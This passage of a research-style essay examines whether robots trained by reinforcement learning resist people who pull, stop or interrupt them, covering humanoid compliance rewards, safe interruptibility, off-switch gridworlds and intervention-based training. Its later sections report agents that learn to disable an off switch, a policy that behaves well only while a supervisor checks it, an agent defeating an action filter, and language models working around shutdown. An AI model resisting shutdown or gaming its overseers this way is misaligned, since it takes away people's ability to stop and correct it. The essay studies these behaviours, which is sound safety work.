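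The skeptics have a good case. The robots that slid along walls got past them by exploiting a simulator setting, which required no drive to overcome obstacles, and the same kind of explanation would cover the robot in the doorway. If that explanation is right, nothing in the robot's training protects the person unless the engineers write that protection into the reward.

The obvious first step is to give people their own penalty:

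R = task reward − k₁ × (contact with objects) − k₂ × (contact with people)

with k₂ much larger than k₁. For this to work, people or realistic stand-ins have to appear in training, and the robot's sensors must be able to tell them from furniture. Hao's results suggest that a large k₂ may still leave the robot passing within a centimetre of someone, so the reward should also charge for closeness. And a robot that has to wait for a person should not lose reward for standing still.

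A penalty on every contact would be wrong for robots that are supposed to touch people. These robots need something like the comfortable band of force described in the first section.

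## Humanoids that resist or yield when a person pulls them

People working near a humanoid sometimes take it by the wrist, steady its torso or hold it back. If the robot resists, it can look defiant. Li and colleagues' experiment with the Unitree G1 is a good test of that impression because they trained similar controllers with and without pulls, and with and without a reward for yielding. One of their tests also included a controller that had learned nothing.

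### How a policy makes an arm stiff or soft

A simple motor controller converts the G1 policy's target angle for each joint into torque:

τ = Kp(q_target − q) − Kd·q̇

Here q is the joint's actual angle, q̇ is its speed, and Kp and Kd are fixed gains. The joint behaves like a damped spring, as in most of the arm tasks of Luo and colleagues.

Suppose a person pulls with 10 newtons on a hand 30 centimetres from the shoulder, and Kp is 40 newton-metres per radian. If the policy keeps its target fixed, the joint turns by 0.075 radians and the hand moves about 2 centimetres. If the policy shifts the target by 0.075 radians against the pull, the hand stays where it was. If it shifts the target by 0.3 radians in the direction of the pull, the hand moves about 11 centimetres. The motor settings are the same in all three cases.

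Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SoftMimic* that a policy's stiffness depends mostly on its reward and training data, and they call it a misconception that weaker motor gains would make a robot gentle. Policies with constant gains could learn anything from very soft to very stiff behaviour.

### A reward that changes during a pull

Li and colleagues trained the three versions described in the first section, both for following a motion and for walking. The third version, which trained with pulls and a new reward, earns at each step

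r = w_task · r_task + 2 · w_force · r_force + r_other

The first term contains the original rewards for following a motion or a commanded velocity. The last contains terms that never change, such as penalties for jerky movement and for reaching the joint limits. The force term is

r_force = exp(−Σ| |Fⱼ| − fⱼ | / β)

where Fⱼ is the pulling force along each of the three axes, fⱼ is a target force that the engineers choose, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as the force moves away from the target.

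With no pull, the weights w_force and w_task are 0 and 1, so the robot has its original reward. During a pull, w_force is the average of exp(−fⱼ/F_s) over the three axes, where F_s is a constant, and w_task is 1 − w_force. The main tests set the target force to zero, which makes w_force 1 and w_task 0, so the robot earns nothing for holding its pose against the pull. In the motion-following task, the tracking terms are worth up to 5 points per step before the pull. During the pull, they are worth nothing and the force term is worth up to 2.

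The pull is a simulated spring. The software picks a part of the robot's body, attaches one end of the spring to it, fixes the other end at a nearby point in the room and limits the force. As the robot moves towards that point, the spring slackens and the force reward rises. The reward doesn't specify how to move, so the robot can bend an arm, lean or take a step. The simulator switches the reward weights during a pull, but the policy receives no signal that a pull is under way and has to respond to its effects on the robot's body.

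### Training on pulls made the robot stiffer

For the motion-following task, Li and colleagues tested every policy in 224 simulated scenarios, combining seven places on the body, eight horizontal directions, two forces (5 and 10 newtons) and two starting points in the motion. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and the robot was pulled from second 2 to second 5. They measured how far the pulled body part had moved in the direction of the pull during the last second of pulling, compared with its movement under the same policy without a pull.

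In this test, as reported in the first section, steady pulls moved the version with the original reward and no added pulls an average of 9.96 centimetres, the version with the same reward and added pulls 6.80 centimetres, and the version with the force reward 18.75 centimetres. The researchers trained each version only twice, from different random seeds, but the two runs agreed closely and differed far less than the versions did.

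The second result is what one would expect from the reward. A displaced hand is a tracking error, so a robot that practises being pulled gets better at preventing the displacement rather than becoming more accommodating. The learning curves fit this explanation. Both versions with the original reward gave way less and less as training went on, although only one of them was practising against added pulls.

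The experiment doesn't show which change to the reward made the third version yield. That version gained a reward for low force and lost its tracking reward during pulls, and Li and colleagues report no version with only one of these changes.

A person might also notice less difference between the two robots than the displacements suggest. With a spring of 50 newtons per metre, the original robot moved 0.86 centimetres and the force-rewarded one moved 9.48, but the average force fell only from 7.27 to 6.75 newtons.

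### The exception in walking, and a fall

The walking controllers were commanded to move forward at 0.5 metres per second while a force pulled the right wrist to the side. Under a steady 10-newton pull, the pattern was the same as before. The original version moved 27.10 centimetres, the version trained on pulls moved 20.03, and the force-rewarded version moved 39.38.

With a spring, however, the version trained on pulls moved 16.90 centimetres, compared with 14.82 for the original, and the average force on it was 14.4 newtons, compared with 13.5. The force-rewarded version moved farther still, 19.78 centimetres, but the average force on it was 10.3 newtons. Li and colleagues don't explain why training on pulls increased both displacement and force in this test. One possibility is that the spring's far end stays in place while the robot walks on, so a robot that keeps its speed better stretches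 the spring more and meets a stronger pull.

All three versions completed every walking trial. In one simulated case of a harder task, a spring pulled steadily on a robot's wrist while it copied a dance. The original version resisted, the force grew, and the robot fell. The force-rewarded version moved with the pull and stayed upright.

That fall is evidence against the robot having competently pursued the goal of continuing its dance. A robot that could foresee the consequences would have let its wrist move, because falling ends the dance. The original policy had learned to correct small errors, and it kept correcting as the force built up.

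A test on a heavier robot suggests that this result was not a fluke. In *CompliantWBC*, Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated 70-kilogram humanoid, twice the weight of the G1. A stiff controller that only tracked its target motion succeeded in 59 percent of 100 trials. Their yielding controller succeeded in 98 percent, and the robot's joints reached their torque limits much less often.

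### Other measurements of training with pushes

Several teams have compared robots trained with and without pushes, keeping the tracking goal in both cases. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) report the clearest hardware measurement in *GentleHumanoid*. They pressed a handheld force gauge against the wrist of a standing G1 and recorded the peak force needed to move the arm. The peak was 24.59 newtons for a policy trained without pushes and 51.14 newtons for one trained with pushes of up to 30 newtons on its hands. Often the torso shifted before the arm gave way, and the robot lost its balance.

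Their simulation gave the opposite result at the hand. When a force pulled outward on the robot's arms during a hug, the force settled above 20 newtons for the policy trained without pushes and at a little over 13 for the one trained with them. The tests used different postures and applied force differently, so neither result invalidates the other, but together they show that a robot can be stiffer in one test than in another.

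In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) also kept the reward the same and added random forces on the hands during training. On a real G1, the arm then held larger loads with less displacement. This result agrees with the gauge readings, but it is weak additional evidence because they ran each policy only once in that test.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CHIP*, measured the consequences of stiffness by having two real humanoids lift boxes and balls together. Robots that had been pushed during training but given no way to yield completed 1 lift out of 20, because they pressed so hard from both sides that the object became unstable. Robots that had never been pushed during training completed 8.

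| Test | No added pushes in training | Pushes in training, no reward for yielding | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: displacement while following a motion, steady pull | 9.96 cm | 6.80 cm | Simulation |
| Li and colleagues: displacement while walking, 10 N pull | 27.10 cm | 20.03 cm | Simulation |
| Li and colleagues: displacement while walking, spring | 14.82 cm | 16.90 cm | Simulation |
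| Lu and colleagues: peak force to move the wrist | 24.59 N | 51.14 N | Real robot |
| Lu and colleagues: force at the hand in a hug | Above 20 N | Above 13 N | Simulation |
| Chen and colleagues: joint lifts that succeeded | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Real robots |

Training on pushes tends to make a robot resist more if displacement still counts as an error, though two of the six rows are exceptions. Engineers push nearly every walking robot at random during training to keep it from falling, and this can also make the robot harder for a person to move.

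Some jobs require a humanoid to resist outside forces. *ThorArena* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids that push and carry things, scores controllers by how accurately they keep to a motion under such forces. The Thor2 controller's average position error was about 3 centimetres or less under weaker forces and only slightly more under stronger ones. The SONIC controller gave way to keep its balance and lost accuracy. Thor2's stiffness would be useful in a robot carrying a full bucket of water, but unwelcome in one that a person is trying to guide by the hand.

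### A controller that resists without learning

In the walking test, Li and colleagues also included model predictive control, a classical method with no learned policy. Many times a second, the software predicts the effects of different motor commands over a short period, picks the sequence that best meets a hand-written objective, and carries out the first step. The controller was not trained through trial and error with a reward, either for walking or for responding to a pull.

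It gave way the least. Under a 10-newton pull, its wrist moved 2.26 centimetres, compared with 27.10 for the original learned controller. Under a 5-newton pull, the distances were 1.49 and 13.75 centimetres.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the predictive controller completed only 75 percent of its trials, and the displacement figure leaves out the rest. It also ran in a different simulator from the learned controllers, and its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. The comparison therefore can't show that learning makes a robot softer.

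A robot can resist a pull without having learned to. The controller in this case has an objective that counts departures from the planned movement as errors, and it computes motor commands that reduce them. A robot's objective can explain the stiffness of both this robot and the learned one, whereas a drive acquired in training could explain only the learned robot's.

The researchers then made the same controller yield by adding a rule that moves its target when something pulls on the robot:

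4ẍ + 30ẋ + 50x = F

Here x is the shift of the target in metres and F is the pull in newtons. Under a steady pull, the target comes to rest at x = F/50, so 10 newtons should shift it by 20 centimetres. The wrist moved 18.92 centimetres. The new rule changed which position counted as correct but left the planning method unchanged. Yielding lowered the robot's completion rate to half of its trials at 10 newtons. The rule also relied on the exact force from the simulator, which a robot without force sensors would have to estimate.

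This result narrows the skeptics' argument a little. They attribute persistence to narrow reward design, but the predictive controller has no reward in the sense of a score for trial-and-error learning. It does share a tracking objective with the learned robots. The two learned versions had identical rewards but differed in stiffness because only one had practised against pulls. The explanation therefore has to include both the objective and the practice.

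### Three other ways to make a humanoid yield

Three projects from late 2025 also taught the G1 to give way, and each changed a different part of the training.

Margolis and colleagues changed the motion that earns the reward. Before training, their software works out how the whole body should move if a force F acts on a hand. The hand's new position is

p_new = p_original + F/K

where K is the stiffness that an operator asks for. With K at 40 newtons per metre, a 10-newton pull should move the hand 25 centimetres. With K at 1,000, it should move 1 centimetre. The software adjusts the rest of the body so that the feet stay in place and the robot keeps its balance. During training, the policy receives the original motion as its instruction but earns reward for matching the altered one, so it has to work out from its own joints that something is pulling.

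The comparison robot trained with the same forces, but its reward favoured only the original motion. In simulation, its stiffness stayed at about 550 newtons per metre, so a 10-newton pull would move its hand less than 2 centimetres. The yielding robot's stiffness followed the operator's setting across most of the range. The difference can't come from one robot having been pulled more during training, because the forces were the same for both.

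The soft setting roughly halved the contact force when the simulated robots hit a wall, a table corner or a misplaced box. It also made the robot less accurate in some undisturbed motions. In a dance, the average joint error was 11.1 degrees, compared with 5.2 for the stiff version, but in walking the two were almost equal. Margolis and colleagues showed the real robot yielding to people and objects but published no force measurements from those demonstrations.

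Lu and colleagues rewarded the robot for moving like a simple simulated model in which a spring pulls each shoulder, elbow and hand towards its target, while any outside force pushes it away. An ordinary spring pulls harder the further it stretches, so a person would meet more resistance the further they moved the arm. The researchers therefore capped the spring's force at a limit between 5 and 15 newtons, which the operator can change while the robot is running. A separate penalty applies when the contact force exceeds the limit by more than 10 newtons.

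With the limit set to 10 newtons, the real robot's arm moved at around that force in several postures, though it sometimes overshot by 1 to 3 newtons. The two comparison policies peaked at 24.59 and 51.14 newtons. When the robot hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, the yielding policy kept the force steady even if the mannequin stood in the wrong place, while the other two produced higher and less predictable forces. Those two also gripped a balloon so hard that it eventually deformed and the robot lost its balance.

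Chen and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the instruction. Suppose a recorded motion puts the robot's hand 30 centimetres in front of its chest, and the simulator pushes the hand forward with 10 newtons. If the robot is supposed to give way by 1 centimetre per newton, the software tells the policy to hold the hand at 20 centimetres. The reward is still highest at 30. From many such examples, the policy learns to end up 10 centimetres beyond its instruction when something pushes it forward with 10 newtons. In general, the policy receives the target

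g − f/k

where g is the recorded position, f the push and 1/k the amount of yielding per newton.

The reward can still determine whether a robot resists, even though the stiff and the soft robot have the same reward formula, because the reward's effect depends on what the policy receives. Here, the instruction is deliberately wrong by the amount that makes giving way to a push earn the most reward.

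The robots trained this way succeeded in 16 of 20 joint lifts. Chen and colleagues publish no force readings for them, and note that the G1 lacks accurate wrist force sensors.

| Work | What changed in training | Force or stiffness results | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reward during a pull | 10.3 N on average while walking on a spring, against 13.5 N (simulation) | Demonstrations without measurements |
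| Margolis and colleagues | Motion that earns reward | Adjustable from 40 to 1,000 N/m, against about 550 N/m (simulation) | Demonstrations without force measurements |
| Lu and colleagues | Reward for moving like a spring with capped force | About 10 N at the wrist, against 24.59 and 51.14 N (real robot) | Force gauge and pressure sensors |
| Chen and colleagues | Instruction given to the policy | None published | 16 of 20 joint lifts |

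Li and colleagues ran the published policies from two of these projects through their own motion-following test. Under steady pulls, the policy of Margolis and colleagues moved farthest, 21.69 centimetres, but completed only 91 percent of trials. The policy of Lu and colleagues moved 13.42 centimetres and completed 95 percent, and Li and colleagues' own policy moved 18.75 centimetres and completed 99.8 percent. The test favoured Li and colleagues' robot because it included pulls on the torso, knees and ankles, while the Margolis policy had trained only with forces on the hands and the Lu policy only with forces on the arms and shoulders.

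### Yielding to a hand and accepting control

These robots follow a person's hand, and so seem to accept that person's control, only while the person keeps pulling. Li and colleagues designed theirs to resume its task on release, and they count a quick return as a success. After a steady pull, the force-rewarded robot's average tracking error was only 0.19 millimetres larger than if nothing had touched it. The recorded dance keeps running during the pull, so the robot rejoins it at the current step.

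How a robot moves after a person lets go depends on its instruction. A robot with a velocity command receives no position to return to, so if someone drags it a metre to the left, it should walk on from there. A robot that follows a recorded motion receives its distance from its intended position, so it should come back. Someone who had moved it out of a doorway might then see it return and conclude that it was being stubborn. Nobody reports testing the doorway case, but it follows from the two controllers' inputs.

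Roboticists noticed this problem before the current humanoids existed. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee too high above a table. When a person pushes the arm down, a conventional yielding arm gives way but rises again as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. The robot treats the push as a disturbance, although the person meant it as a correction.

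Their alternative is to let the push change the robot's objective. The robot estimates how much the person cares about features such as the mug's height or tilt, and updates that estimate with each push. If someone pushes the mug closer to one table, the arm will also carry it closer to the next table. A push meant to lower the mug may also tilt it by accident, so the researchers limited each update to the feature the person most likely meant to correct. In studies with a real arm, participants preferred the robot that learned from their pushes, and it did the task better. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the idea by interpreting several pushes together.

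The system of Chen and colleagues has a feature that falls between these two. It can gradually move the hand's target towards wherever the hand actually is:

new target = α · (hand position) + (1 − α) · (old target)

If α were 0.1 and a person held the hand still, about a third of the original gap would remain after ten updates, so the hand would spring back much less when released. But the robot would not have learned anything about the task, and the next instruction from its operator would replace the target.

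Yielding can even make a robot more persistent. In a separate simulated test with two-second pulls of 50 and 70 newtons, the force-rewarded robot of Li and colleagues completed its walk more often than any of the others. *Compliant GMT* (2026) reports a similar benefit for two humanoids carrying out tasks under the direction of a vision-language-action model, one with a yielding motion controller and the other with SONIC. They performed about equally well when undisturbed, but the yielding one did better under outside forces. In both cases, yielding helped the robot complete its task because it stayed on its feet and could continue.

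A person may still be able to stop a robot by hand, but the force needed depends on a setting in its training reward. When Li and colleagues raised the target force in their reward, a person had to pull the real G1 harder to stop its forward movement, after which it stepped in place. The added resistance doesn't show that the robot had a stronger will to walk. The same caution applies to humanoids that seemed to struggle with their handlers in public.

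Stiffness is also a poor guide to whether a robot obeys a stop command. The walking policy receives its velocity command separately from any pull, and training rewards it for matching that command even when the commanded speed is zero. A stiff robot could stop at once when told to, and a software fault could leave a soft robot following a person's hand after its operator had sent a stop command. None of these projects reports sending a stop command while someone was pulling the robot. That would be a useful test, because the command and the pull would compete.

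To accept control, the robot would also have to distinguish a person who means to stop it from other causes of force. The controller of Do and colleagues estimates outside forces from body readings alone, without a force sensor, and its internal signals separate pulls on the left arm, the right arm and the pelvis. The estimated direction is typically off by 33 degrees for the weakest forces and by 19 degrees for the strongest. However, the controller's training included no labels for who applied a force or why.

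The reward formula of Li and colleagues could give a robot an incentive to influence when people pulled it, if it were able to. In the motion-following task, the tracking and force terms together are worth up to 5 points per step without a pull and only up to 2 during one, so a robot would gain by preventing pulls. In the walking task, the two tracking terms are worth at most 1.5 and the force term up to 2, so a robot that had moved to the slack end of its spring could earn more while the simulator still counted the pull as active than after it ended. But the simulator decided when each pull began and ended regardless of what the robot did, so the robot could not learn to avoid or prolong pulls in either task.

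## What a robot learns from being interrupted

Unlike Li and colleagues' simulated humanoid, real robots often have some influence over when people interrupt them, if only because people stop them more often in some places than in others. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether people can repeatedly interrupt a learning robot without teaching it to prevent or cause the interruptions. They call a robot "safely interruptible" if it learns to do neither.

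### A warehouse robot that stays indoors

Their example is an imaginary warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns more. Suppose a day of carrying earns 1.5 points and a day of sorting earns 1. It rains on half of all days, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down outside and takes it in, so it earns nothing that day. The average for going outside is then

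½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75

which is less than 1. A robot that learns from these averages stays indoors. In the paper the rewards are 1 and 0.6, with the same result.

The owners only wanted to keep the robot dry, but they have taught it to avoid the place where they interrupt it. Nobody would call the robot defiant for sorting boxes instead. But if it could close a door behind it so that no one could reach it in the rain, and then keep working, its outdoor average would rise from 0.75 back to 1.5. The same learning process would then favour closing the door.

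The remedy starts with changing how the software records an interruption. If the record shows that the robot chose to carry boxes and then received no reward, interruptions for rain lower the estimated value of carrying boxes. Orseau and Armstrong instead let the stop signal temporarily replace the robot's policy with another, such as going back inside, and the record shows the robot taking that other action. Carrying boxes keeps its value of 1.5 because the robot received a reward of 1.5 every time it carried them. Whether going outside also keeps its value depends on the learning algorithm.

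### Why Q-learning goes outside and Sarsa stays in

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods for estimating how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, both move their estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the new situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the robot takes next)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. The difference matters when a person forces the next action on the robot, because Sarsa's target then contains the forced action and Q-learning's does not.

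In the warehouse, the robot earns no reward for going outside. Once there, it either carries boxes for a reward of 1.5 or, if a person interrupts it, goes back in for a reward of 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1.5, the better of the two outcomes, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages over what happened next and gets 0.75, so the robot stays in.

Sarsa needs only a small change. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes its target using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one a person forced on it. As the robot explores less and less, its estimated value for going outside also approaches 1.5.

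The robot that goes out every day gets an average reward of 0.75 when it could have had 1. It acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, which is what Orseau and Armstrong want, because they don't consider the interruptions part of the task. Their second example shows that the policy with the highest reward can be the wrong one. An agent can take an action worth 1, which leads to a place where someone may interrupt it, or an action worth 0.9, which doesn't lead there. If interruptions there are at least 50 percent likely, the policy with the highest reward always takes the 0.9 action. An algorithm that reliably found that policy would therefore learn to avoid being interrupted.

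### What the proofs assume

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. The proofs assume a world with a finite number of situations in which the agent can always get from any one to any other, so it can undo any mistake. That assumption fails for a robot that can fall down a staircase and break. The proofs also require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, so the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the robot may still have a bias against interruptions at any point before then.

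Interruptions get in the way of this exploration. If a person stops the robot every time it reaches a certain doorway, the robot never learns what its other actions there would have led to. In the proofs, the stop signal therefore fails at random, less and less often over time. In one schedule, the signal works with probability 1 − c/√n on the robot's nth visit to a situation. With c set to 1, that is 90 percent on the hundredth visit and 99 percent on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the signal reliable sooner but gives the robot fewer chances to explore. Few owners of a heavy robot would accept a stop signal that works only 90 percent of the time, and an emergency stop that cuts the motor power has no such schedule.

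Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker guarantee for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

They leave open whether engineers can do the same for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated value. This gap is important for robots because PPO, one of the algorithms behind the furniture-pushing robots, is a policy-search method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, as not safely interruptible unless someone modifies them.

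### One off switch and four algorithms

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms on small simulated tasks in which something overrides the agent's actions. In one task, adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may use an off switch to stop it on the way. A button away from the direct route disables the off switch and has no other use.

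Q-learning left the button alone, and so did Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa. Ordinary Sarsa learned to press it, as did an evolution strategy, an algorithm that tries many variants of a policy and favours those that earn the most. All four had the same reward and the same off switch. However, individual training runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

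These differences depend on whether the quantity that an algorithm estimates includes the effect of the overrides. Researchers had attributed them to whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or can learn about a different one ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt show that Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still doesn't interfere with the switch.

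Leaving interruptions out of what a robot learns from has a drawback. In another task, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and the goal is harder to reach. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone picked up the whisky, while the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. In a physical robot, the whisky might be a shortcut that damages a motor. An algorithm that ignores a person's override may also ignore the damage, since in both cases the robot does something its policy didn't choose.

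The third task is about oversight. The agent chooses between a real job and a simulated one, and can do either job properly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Cheating always earns one more point. If the agent chooses the real job, a supervisor first checks how its policy would behave in the simulation, and aborts the episode if the agent would cheat there. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the job it did not choose. The last column follows from the published rewards.

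| Algorithm | Job chosen | In the simulation | In the real job | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works properly | Cheats | 2.7 |
| Working properly throughout, for comparison | Real | Works properly | Works properly | 1.8 |

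All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. The evolution strategy produced the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well when the supervisor checks it and cheats afterwards. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their lower reward, because their policies cheat in the simulation too, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. They also mention an earlier project by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

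Pressing a button whose only function is to prevent interruptions is resistance to control by the definition in the first section. A narrow reward, combined with the wrong algorithm, produced that resistance. The skeptics are therefore right about the role of the reward, but they usually offer narrow reward design as an alternative explanation to resistance, and here it was the cause. These agents operated on small grids, though, and a robot would have to discover what the button does through slow and expensive practice.

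### Whether a stop counts as an ending

Most robots train in episodes, so when someone stops a robot, the software has to record either that the task is over or that the recording merely broke off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters. Algorithms that learn from value estimates use one target for true endings and another for everything else:

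true ending: r

otherwise: r + γ × (estimated value of the new situation)

A fall that wrecks the robot is a true ending, because no more reward can follow. If time runs out while a robot is walking well, it would have kept earning reward, so the software should keep its estimate of future reward. Pardo and colleagues add that this applies to any early stop the environment did not cause. That seems to include a person pressing a stop button for reasons of their own.

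If a robot earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. If it instead loses 1 point per step and has no chance of success, continuing is worth −100 points.

| | Value of continuing | Value after a stop logged as an ending | Value after a stop logged as a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 1 point per step | 100 | 0 | 100 |
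| Loses 1 point per step, cannot succeed | −100 | 0 | −100 |

In the first row, a robot whose software logs stops as endings stands to lose 100 points if it is stopped, so training favours anything that makes a stop less likely. In the second row the sign is reversed, so the robot does better by getting someone to stop it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* makes the general point that if a shutdown counts as zero, an agent gains by either preventing it or seeking it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. Logging the stop as a time limit removes both incentives, as long as the value estimates are accurate.

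The second row may explain why the simulated arm collided in every training episode when collisions ended the episode. In Hao's main experiments, the arm lost 0.05 reward per step on the way to its goal and 0.2 for a collision. With the same penalties, an arm that had not yet learned to reach the goal would lose less by crashing at once than by wandering for more than four further steps, so it would have an incentive to end the episode. The grasping arms had a similar incentive when another attempt was likely to fail, but they had an action for ending the episode.

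Pardo and colleagues compared two ways of recording time limits when training standard simulated walkers. They trained a one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. When they kept the future value at each time limit, the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. It did much worse when they recorded time limits as endings.

They also trained a hopper with the remaining time as an input, treating the time limit as a real end to the task. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained it a little distance, because falling no longer mattered. A robot that knows when its shutdown is due could likewise become reckless shortly before it, if nothing after the shutdown counts toward its reward. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off every night at two o'clock. They would want it to prepare for the shutdown, for instance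 by not leaving a job half done, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

It is hard to tell from the outside how a given robot's training recorded interruptions. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices in simulated walking, found significant improvements from not treating time limits as endings, and notes that researchers often overlook or don't document this choice. Two robots could therefore have the same published reward but opposite incentives towards being stopped.

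### An arm whose only reward is not being interrupted

Some engineers make interruptions part of the reward on purpose. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a real robot arm with no reward for the task itself. The arm loses 1 point for the step just before a person takes over, and every other step is worth 0. The arm gets the best possible return, 0, if nobody ever intervenes.

Their reason is that people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash shows a self-driving car very little about good driving. But the braking does show that something had already gone wrong, so the car should learn to avoid getting into that position.

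The arm, a Franka Research 3, had two cameras on its wrist and received commands ten times a second. Each episode lasted up to five seconds. A person watched with a hand near a 3D mouse and could take control from the policy by touching the mouse. Training began with five mediocre demonstrations. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on a second task, it unfolded a piece of cloth in 95 percent of trials.

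In simulation, Luo and colleagues varied how good the supervisor was. One supervisor could walk only about 20 percent as well as a reference expert, but judged accurately when the robot was doing badly. The robot it supervised reached 103 percent of the expert's score, while two methods that copy the supervisor's corrections reached about 12 percent.

| Supervisor's judgement of when to intervene | Score of the trained walker |
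|---|---|
| Based on a good estimate of value | 103 |
| Based on a middling estimate | 67 |
| Based on a poor estimate | 34 |
| Random | 19 |

The robot's reward was the same in every row, −1 for an intervention, so what it learned depended on when the supervisor stepped in.

### What such a robot learns to avoid

An arm trained like this learns to avoid interventions. It could do so by doing the task well, by doing something that looks fine to the operator, or by delaying the intervention. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, a takeover one second away lowers the arm's discounted return by about 0.90 points, and one five seconds away lowers it by about 0.61.

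In the peg and cloth tasks, the arm had few ways to avoid a takeover other than doing the task better. The operator intervened whenever the arm seemed to be doing badly, so standing still would have brought a takeover too. The cameras were on the wrist, facing the work, so the policy had little chance to learn about the operator or the mouse. The arm therefore avoided the clumsy movements that came before takeovers, as its designers wanted.

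In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander with a less attentive supervisor, an emergency stop that triggered only when the lander came down too fast near the ground. The RLIF method produced a lander that avoided the stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

They explain this geometrically. The policies that lead to the fewest interventions form a set. This set contains only the right policy if the supervisor objects to every wrong move, but it is huge and consists mostly of useless policies if the supervisor objects to only a single bad move. RLIF's reward is in effect zero everywhere within the set, so it doesn't favor policies that complete the task. Pronovost and colleagues add a preference for staying close to an earlier, half-competent policy, which enables the lander to land.

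In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person monitored a real robot travelling on pavements and switched off its autonomy whenever it did something undesirable. A neural network learned from these records to predict which actions would lead to a switch-off, based on the robot's sensor readings. The robot then planned its route to avoid switch-offs. It coped with parked bicycles, dense foliage and sun glare, and did better than robots trained by imitation or by other reinforcement learning methods.

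The robot's software treats driving off the kerb as bad only because a person tends to switch off the autonomy afterwards. Suppose that person always stepped in front of the camera first. The network could then learn to predict a switch-off from the sight of the person approaching, and the planner would choose actions that had previously been followed by fewer switch-offs, such as turning away. Nobody reports this happening, but moving out of reach before the person can switch off the autonomy would count as resistance to control, and here it could come from a method meant to make the robot drive better.

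### When a robot can learn to avoid being stopped

These cases suggest that a robot can learn from its reward to avoid interruptions only if it was interrupted during training, could affect whether or when that happened, and received less return as a result. The algorithm must also take that loss into account, as the off-switch task shows, and the robot must find a way to avoid interruptions by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

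| Case | Could the robot affect the interruption? | Did the interruption lower its estimated return? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid pulled while following a motion | No | Yes | Nothing about avoiding pulls |
| HIL-SERL arms with human takeovers | Yes, by working better | No penalty for a takeover | To do the task |
| RLIF arm | Yes, by moving differently | Yes, by 1 point | To avoid movements that led to takeovers |
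| Off-switch task, ordinary Sarsa | Yes, with a button | Yes | To disable the switch |
| Off-switch task, Q-learning | Yes, with a button | No, the estimate leaves it out | To leave the switch alone |

Most of the walking, getting-up and furniture-pushing robots in the earlier sections don't meet the condition, because nobody interrupted them in training in a way they could have influenced. This supports the skeptics more strongly than the narrowness of the reward does. But it applies only to what a robot learns from its own reward. A robot directed by a language model could respond to a shutdown it has never experienced, because the model's training text describes shutdowns. In experiments, language models have worked around them.

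Training with human takeovers is now common for robot arms, and designers differ on whether a takeover should reduce the robot's reward. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the software marks which actions came from a person, but the robot earns reward only for completing the task. If a takeover ends in success, the estimated value of the situation that preceded it rises, so the robot has no incentive to avoid that situation.

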